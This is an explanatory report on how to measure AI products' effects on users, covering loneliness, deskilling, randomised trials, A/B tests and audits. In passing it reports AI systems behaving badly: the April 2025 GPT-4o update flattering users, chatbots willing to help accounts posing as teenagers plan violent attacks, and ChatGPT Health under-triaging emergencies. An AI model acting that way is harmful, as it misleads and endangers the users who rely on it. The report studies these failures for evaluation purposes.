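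An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot made one user in fifty lonelier by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the others. Average loneliness would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for any of these trials to detect reliably, but among 100 million users two million would be much lonelier. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users. A trial of a few hundred or a few thousand adults is a poor way to measure how often such cases occur.

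Short-term comfort should be weighed against these harms. The students who talked to Sam felt better afterwards, and an hour of relief on a bad evening is worth something even if it changes nothing by the end of the fortnight. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Without a chatbot, a widower who cannot leave his house may have no conversation at all.

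No one knows whether such comfort becomes harmful after years of use. None of these randomised trials kept people in their assigned conditions for more than about four weeks, and Folk and Dunn's year-long study did not control who used chatbots.

The deactivation experiment may also have left out the people most at risk. To take part, users had to be willing to give up AI for two weeks if paid $40 a week. Someone who depends on a chatbot for company, and would be distressed to lose it, might well have refused.

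## Loss of skill, persistence and independent judgement

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people to see how it had affected their loneliness. Taking it away is also how to find out whether people can still do their work without it, because an assistant's help can hide a decline in the user's ability.

Suppose a translator starts using an assistant in January. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for her accuracy on comparable documents.

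| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 80 | 90 |
| Without the assistant | 70 | 60 |

The developer's log contains only the documents the translator produced with the assistant, so it shows her score rising from 80 to 90. Someone would have to test her without the assistant in both January and December to discover that she has become a worse translator. The assistant added 10 points to her unaided score in January and 30 in December, but 10 of those 30 points come from her own decline. A company that judged its product by how much worse people do without it would therefore count her lost skill as a benefit.

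Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that there is a gap in measurement, because current records could not show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Trials measure unaided ability, but in about a thousand people at most. Fan does not claim that this erosion is happening.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from an online maths platform that records both everyday practice and supervised tests. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students completed word problems, which a chatbot can answer, faster when unsupervised. Their unsupervised results appeared to improve, but their results in supervised tests without AI got worse. The study inferred that students were using AI rather than assigning them to use it. If the students themselves had simply changed, they would probably have become faster under supervision too, but they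 did not.

### Not learning, losing and giving up

People can do badly without an assistant because they never learned the skill, have lost it, or stop trying sooner. Discussions of deskilling often merge these causes, although they need different tests.

Researchers can test whether AI prevents learning by giving an assistant to a random half of a group of beginners, then testing everyone without it. This can take an afternoon, though a later test is more informative. To study skill loss, researchers need people who already had the skill, a measurement from before they used AI, and probably months of use. To detect giving up, they have to record separately whether people attempt a task and whether they succeed.

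### Practising maths with a chatbot

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the largest school trial, run at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without any help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes only, with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutor version that gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer.

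The first row of the table gives average scores out of 100 for the classes without AI. The other rows add the estimated effect of each chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. Both products would look successful if judged by practice scores alone.

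One possible explanation is that students relied on the plain chatbot instead of working through the problems. Bastani and colleagues think this more likely than that the chatbot taught them mistakes. It answered the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", correctly only 51% of the time, but its logical errors, by far the most common kind, had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam questions.

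The trial does not establish that hints alone made the difference, because the tutor version also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Each exam came in the same session as the practice, so the results don't show what students remembered later. Fan cites a smaller trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

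The Turkish students misjudged their own learning. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better. Programmers in a METR trial also misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

### Learning a new programming library

Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 experienced programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI help.

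The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. They also reported learning more than the AI group, so this loss may have been easier to notice than the one in the Turkish school.

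Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write the code averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took the longest and averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. A programmer who wants to understand a library will probably ask more about it and learn more anyway.

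Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies show how hard it can be to measure unaided ability. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. Without such checks, a remote test may measure assisted performance instead.

### Giving up sooner

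People who skip problems they could have solved get lower scores even if they haven't lost any skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this in three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems, with a button to skip them.

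The table shows what happened on those last three problems. "AI" means people who had used or could have used the assistant earlier.

| Experiment | Solved: AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 667 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 201 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the largest experiment.

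The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so the groups were no longer comparable. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a pretest that everyone took without help. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6 for problems solved and from 9 points to 3 for problems skipped.

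The evidence that people solved fewer problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more. The lower scores are not very surprising, since one group had just practised up to 12 similar problems alone and the other had often copied answers. The increase in skipping is more novel, but participants had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

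Liu and colleagues also asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly took ready answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the group without AI.

This comparison favours hints, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may not be comparable. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had an assistant. Both groups had worked alone, so the assistant can hardly explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated, although the short pretest showed no significant difference between the groups. If so, the people who took ready answers may have been weaker or less motivated to begin with. To test whether hints are better, researchers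 would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after.

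*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Patients would not have reported the problem, because someone whose doctor overlooks an adenoma is told that the result is good.

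The doctors may have come to rely on the marks. Romańczyk told reporters that the result had surprised him and that over-reliance might be part of the cause (Fortune, 2025). But the study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed could also have lowered the rate. The data run from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, so the study roughly compares autumn with winter. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, HMP Global Learning Network reports. However, the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences such as age and sex.

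A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than adenoma detection. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

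Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors work without AI again. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI much, since their detection rate did not improve while they had it.

The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first. One would expect them to have improved in that time, so a flat result could mean that AI had prevented some learning.

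Two other studies are encouraging but have similar weaknesses. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection held up over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over such a long period makes this result hard to interpret. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

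### AI help that improved unaided work

In some randomised trials, people given AI help later did better unaided than people who had not had it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. The AI group then scored higher on an unaided test, by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 students according to Fan, and still had a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, though again the students chose how to use it.

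This result may differ from the fraction experiments because the AI replaced a different activity. An assistant that solves fractions takes away practice at the skill being tested. Contractor and Reyes's students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which may have been a better way to learn about the topic.

Results also look better when the learner has to do the work. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues that Fan describes, 968 adults practised empathetic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their skills improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people learning maths, scores rose by 17% with help written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% with no help. Gains with help written by human tutors did not differ significantly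 from those with ChatGPT's help.

AI companies now offer study modes meant to guide students instead of answering for them. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no published evaluation of whether any of these modes improves learning. Usage logs give only weak evidence of how much students need them. Fan cites an Anthropic report on 574,740 student conversations, about 47% of which were direct requests in which the student gave an instruction and took the result. Some of those students may have been avoiding the work of learning, while others may have already known how to do the task.

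### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill may not harm a person if the tool that replaced it is always available and always right. Sharma and colleagues' navigator, who can no longer steer by the stars, still reaches port with GPS. The translator in the invented example used to score 70 on her own, and now scores 90 with her assistant and 60 without it. Her average is higher than before if the assistant is available for more than a third of her work.

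Many trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas during colonoscopy, according to a media release that Scimex published on the Polish study. A hospital that used AI for every colonoscopy might therefore serve its patients better even if its doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without it.

Averages are a poor guide, though, when the tool fails at the worst moment. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. If an autopilot works on 999 flights out of 1,000, one crew still has to fly by hand, perhaps in bad weather and after months with little practice.

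The defence also fails when the user has to catch the tool's mistakes. People who trust an assistant may stop checking its answers, and people who have lost the underlying skill can miss errors even when they check carefully. The debugging gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial matters because programmers who let AI write their code still need to recognise when it is wrong. The translator's score of 90 may itself depend on corrections she makes. If she stops noticing mistakes, the log will record fewer corrections, and the developer may conclude that the assistant's translations have improved.

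Learners have more to lose because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. A calculator can add fractions, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. An experienced doctor who becomes careless may recover after a few weeks without AI, but a student who skipped a year of practice would have to make it up later, probably while classmates move on to something harder.

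Judgement is harder to replace than arithmetic, because people need it to decide when to rely on a tool. There is little evidence about how AI use affects it. The reading experiment comes closest to testing this, but answering a few exam questions is very different from deciding whether to leave a job or whom to believe. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which frequent AI users had weaker critical thinking, but these surveys cannot show whether AI use was the cause.

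A person can reasonably choose to let a skill go, but only if she knows she is losing it. The Turkish students who did worse in their exams thought they had learned as much as everyone else.

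## Randomised trials and developers' A/B tests

The Turkish students could not know how much they would have learned without the chatbot, because no one can learn the same lesson for the first time both with and without it. Random assignment makes this comparison possible for groups, because the people assigned to go without the system show roughly how the others would have fared without it.

### Five designs

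Chance can decide who starts using a system, who stops, or which version people get. These designs study different people and estimate different effects.

| Design | What chance decides | Who is studied | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting access | Who gets the system | Mostly people who do not use it yet | Starting to use it |
| Encouraging use | Who gets a reminder, discount or lesson | People who use it only because of the encouragement | Using it, for those people |
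| Deactivation | Who gives it up for a while | Existing users willing to stop | Going without it after getting used to it |
| Comparing versions | Which version each person gets | People who use either version | The difference between the versions |
| Long-term holdout | Who keeps the old product | The product's ordinary users | All changes since the holdout began, combined |

Trials that give people access to AI, like the one in the Turkish school, are becoming harder to run because more people have already used it, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Some participants in control groups also use AI when they aren't supposed to, as in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, which makes any effect look smaller.

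When researchers cannot enforce a ban, they can encourage use. Suppose they send a free subscription and weekly reminders to a random half of a group. In that half, 50% of people use the chatbot, compared with 30% in the other half, and average loneliness is 0.02 standard deviations higher. If the offer affected loneliness only by getting people to use the chatbot, the whole difference comes from the 20% who used it because of the offer. Using it raised their loneliness by an average of 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.10 standard deviations. The estimate does not apply to people who would have used the chatbot anyway or to those who did not use it even with the offer.

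Deactivation experiments study people who already use a product, and stopping does not simply reverse the effects of starting. Lost skill can make an assistant look more useful than it is, as with the translator. A man who has drifted away from his friends over a year may not get them back during a two-week experiment, so the experiment can miss that harm.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot can show which one is worse, but not whether people would be better off using neither. If both make their users equally lonely, the comparison finds no difference. The ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had this problem because it didn't include a group without a chatbot.

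In a long-term holdout, a company keeps a small random share of users on the old product for, say, a year, while everyone else gets each update. This can reveal harm that builds up from changes too small to detect individually. If 20 updates each raised loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations, each would probably pass its own test, but together they would raise it by 0.20. But the company has to keep the old product running, and the holdout users miss real improvements.

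### How many people a trial needs

For two equal groups and an outcome measured on a scale, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. The standard error of the difference between two group averages is √(2/n) standard deviations, and the formula comes from setting d equal to 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times that error.

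The number of people needed to detect an effect quadruples each time the effect halves. Detecting an effect of 0.30 requires about 175 people per group, while detecting one of 0.10, roughly the change in loneliness when people gave up ChatGPT, requires about 1,570.

A trial needs fewer people if it measures them both before and after, because adjusting for the first score removes some of the variation caused by lasting differences between people. If the first and last scores have a correlation of r, this adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the trial that needed 1,570 people would need about 565.

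Rare harms require far more people. For a harm that affects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the formula becomes:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose a new version of a chatbot doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 users. Detecting the increase would take about 235,000 people per group, with about 24 cases expected in the group using the old version and 47 in the group using the new one. Few academic teams could recruit that many people. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, so both groups together would have been less than 0.1% of its weekly users.

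The calculation assumes that the developer learns of every case. If it learned of only 1%, it would need about 100 times as many users, or over 23 million per group. A developer that relies on complaints to count harms therefore loses much of the advantage of having many users.

### Metrics that approve the wrong version

Even a very large A/B test can lead a developer to choose a harmful version, because it compares versions only on what the developer measures. In Cheng and colleagues' trial, for example, users rated the flattering model higher than the critical one, but those who used it were less willing to apologise.

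Proxy metrics such as ratings and return visits often work well. For example, a version that crashes less is more useful, and people also like it more. The metrics fail when a change raises them without making the product more useful, as flattery does.

The problem can grow over time even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company tests 20 changes in a year. Ten make its chatbot slightly more flattering, ten make it slightly less so, and none has any other effect. If flattery brings people back, and the company releases whatever increases return visits, it will adopt the first ten changes and reject the others, and its chatbot will be ten steps more flattering by the end of the year. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares such decisions to a step of reinforcement learning, in which a training program updates a model only if the update improves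 its score. How closely the comparison fits a company depends on how much weight the company gives to retention.

A developer can measure harm better by keeping the random assignment of an A/B test and inviting a random sample from each group to a survey a month later. The survey could ask how lonely people are, or test what they now believe about a subject they had asked the AI about. With about 1,570 responses per group, it could detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

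### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the first, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, from 2 May 2025, describes how the update passed each of the company's checks.

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small changes to its training separately and then combined them. The April changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, were meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. During training, the model wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and high-scoring answers became more likely. OpenAI acknowledges that the new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favour agreeable answers. The company also saw cases in which memory made the model's flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

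The combined model then went through several reviews. It generally did well on automated tests of maths, coding and chat. Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do, so they were unlikely to catch a model that flattered ordinary users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

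Some expert testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh their vague unease against the approval of the users in its A/B test. It chose to follow the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

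Neither account gives figures from the A/B test, so outsiders cannot judge how strongly users preferred the update. Both are also OpenAI's explanations of its own mistake. They are still good evidence that favourable user metrics can outweigh experts' doubts, because OpenAI had little reason to invent that detail.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let users volunteer to try a version early and comment on it.

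The company also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than a rating given seconds after an answer, but someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for years.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that compared how fast people worked with how fast they thought they worked. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

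Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have lost about 23 minutes while believing they had saved 24.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not generally bad at judging time. They were wrong about the effect of AI, perhaps because they never did the same task both with and without it and so could not compare.

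Usage data would not have revealed the slowdown. In the screen recordings METR analysed, programmers used AI in about 84% of the tasks where they were free to, and many kept using Cursor. Some found that working with AI took less effort, so they may have considered it worthwhile even if it was slower. But they did not know that it was slowing them down, so they could hardly have taken that into account.

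The trial was small, and its programmers knew their projects unusually well, which probably left less for AI to add. It also randomised tasks rather than programmers. This design makes good use of a few participants, but it cannot detect a lasting change in a person, because a programmer who lost skill by using AI on Monday would also be slower on Tuesday's task without it.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first experiment (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new participants (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by then, but it considers the new figures unreliable and likely to understate the gain.

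The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. More programmers refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

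METR plans to try shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running experiments but less reliable. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong such estimates had been.

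### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

The same designs can also show that a system helps. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if all is well, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

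*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in early 2025 in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its warnings, so the team could see what it would have flagged. By the end of the trial, about 20% of visits with the tool finished with an unresolved red warning, compared with about 40% of visits where the warnings were hidden.

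To count errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main seven-week period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They made about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

Two raters who judged the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

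Patients' behaviour would have been a misleading measure of quality. When an officer had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they thought they needed. The comparison was not randomised, but a clinic that judged officers by how many patients went elsewhere might well reward bad prescribing.

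In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool also improved patients' health. Their trial randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for officer and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% in the other group.

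Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. The evidence that the tool improved officers' recorded decisions is therefore fairly strong, but its effect on patients' health remains uncertain.

One reason may be that most patients would have recovered anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says that many primary care patients need little treatment, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. By the sample-size formula, a trial would need about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, over twice as many as this one had. It would need even more because it assigned officers rather than individual patients to groups, and patients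 of the same officer may have similar outcomes.

### How a fair comparison goes wrong

Dropout can undo random assignment. Suppose a trial randomly gives 1,000 people a chatbot and leaves another 1,000 without one. At the end, 150 people in the chatbot group and 100 in the other group are miserable, but 60 of the miserable chatbot users have stopped answering surveys. The researchers find 90 miserable people among the remaining 940 chatbot users, or 9.6%, compared with 10% in the other group. They conclude that the chatbot is harmless, although 15% of the people given it were miserable.

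When the outcome is rare, even a little dropout matters. Agweyu and colleagues lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, about 1% of the total. But each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so a few dozen unrecorded failures could have changed the result.

Participants may also guess the purpose of a study and behave accordingly. Zhao and colleagues asked their control group to give up AI for one day, partly so that both groups would feel they were in the same experiment. Some of METR's programmers said they had used AI more than usual because of the trial, but they were slowed about as much as the rest, so the extra use probably does not explain the slowdown. Users in a developer's A/B test usually do not know they are in one, so they are unlikely to change their behaviour for this reason.

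Short trials can miss benefits as well as harms. In the first month at Penda, while officers were getting used to the tool, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. The larger improvement came after the company fixed technical problems and coached officers to act on the warnings.

A trial can also underestimate an effect that spreads to the control group. One officer at Penda said better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Harm can spread the same way. If half the students in a dormitory get a chatbot and visit their friends less, their friends in the other half become lonelier too, and the difference between the halves shrinks. Researchers could assign whole dormitories instead, but they would need more students because those who live together have similar experiences.

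Finally, the model may be obsolete before the results appear. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients from April to July 2025, and Michigan Public (2026) reported the trial's publication a year later. The trial tested GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released more capable models by the time the patients enrolled. A newer model might prevent more errors, or its wrong advice might persuade officers more often. Results are more likely to apply to newer models when they concern a trait that old and new models share, such as a tendency to give students ready answers. A long-term holdout avoids some of the delay because it keeps running as the product changes.

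### Experiments on people who do not know

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the cheerful posts in certain users' news feeds and some of the gloomy posts in others'. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). It involved 689,003 people, and nobody had told them about it. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The effects were at most about 0.02 standard deviations, and reliably detecting an effect of that size would take around 39,000 people per group.

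Many people were angry when they learned of the experiment. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but hardly anyone who accepts such a policy expects a company to test whether it can make them sadder. The journal later published a statement of concern about whether users had been able to give informed consent or opt out.

One reply is that companies routinely change their products without asking users, and that releasing an untested change to everyone is an experiment without a control group. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses the term "the A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to the comparison but not to the untested release. Suppose an update raises the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 users. Testing it on 235,000 people would harm about 24 more of them than the old version would. Releasing it to 500 million people would harm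 about 50,000 more, and the increase might go unnoticed without a comparison group.

This is a good argument for testing changes that a company would otherwise release to everyone, but a weaker one for making a product worse for some people to study the damage. Facebook does not seem to have been choosing between two news feeds it planned to launch. The argument also assumes that the company measures possible harms and stops the test if it finds them. A company that records only return visits in an A/B test exposes people to the risk of harm without learning much about it.

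Penda's study relied on similar reasoning, but an outside ethics committee reviewed it. The committee did not require separate consent from patients, because the study used routine data and did not change the care they would have received anyway during the gradual rollout. Patients still had to have agreed to Penda's general consent form, which covers research, and they had done so in 78% of otherwise eligible visits. They could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study period.

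A chatbot developer could likewise ask users if they will take part in experiments, without saying which version they will get or when. It could tell participants about the riskier tests afterwards, and have an independent committee review those tests. OpenAI's early trials for volunteers would also deal with consent, but people who enjoy trying new versions may be quite unlike the users most at risk.

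## Audits with simulated users and known answers

In an audit study, investigators pose as users and score the answers against a known standard. This avoids experimenting on people without their knowledge, and nobody acts on the bad advice. Investigators can also count errors that a real user would have believed.

The method comes from tests for discrimination in housing and hiring. Two testers with the same income and references, one Black and one white, ask a letting agent about the same flat. If the agent offers the white tester a viewing and tells the Black tester that the flat has gone, the Black tester has no reason to be suspicious, since flats go quickly. Only someone who knows how both were treated can see the difference. In hiring, researchers send employers pairs of CVs that are nearly identical except for the applicant's name. One pair proves little, so they send hundreds and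 compare how often each group hears back.

Audits of language models often work the same way. Researchers use a name or a dialect to suggest a user's background, then compare the replies (Cha, 2026, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*).

### A triage audit, step by step

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) audited that advice in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

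Auditors begin with cases that have settled answers. In one audit, a team wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to assign each of the 60 cases to one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels as correct. Where no settled answer exists, auditors can sometimes create one, for example by planting defects for an agent to find.

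Auditors then write user profiles that differ in one respect at a time. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for instance because of insurance. This produced 16 versions of each case and 960 responses overall.

Auditors can also give a whole account an identity. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in late 2025. Researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, such as planning a school shooting, on ten chatbots. Eight were willing to help. These scenarios mostly endanger people other than the user, but auditors could use the same accounts to test how chatbots advise a teenager about dieting. To learn whether a chatbot treats teenagers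 differently, they would need to send identical requests from adult accounts.

Auditors have to run each query several times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. Whoever scores the replies should not know which system or profile produced them. The journalists who scored news answers for the EBU and BBC had to use their judgement, but Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided the need for judgement in scoring by making ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters.

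Finally, the auditor compares the scores with the standard and across profiles. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), advising these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended more urgent care than the physicians did in 65% of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home.

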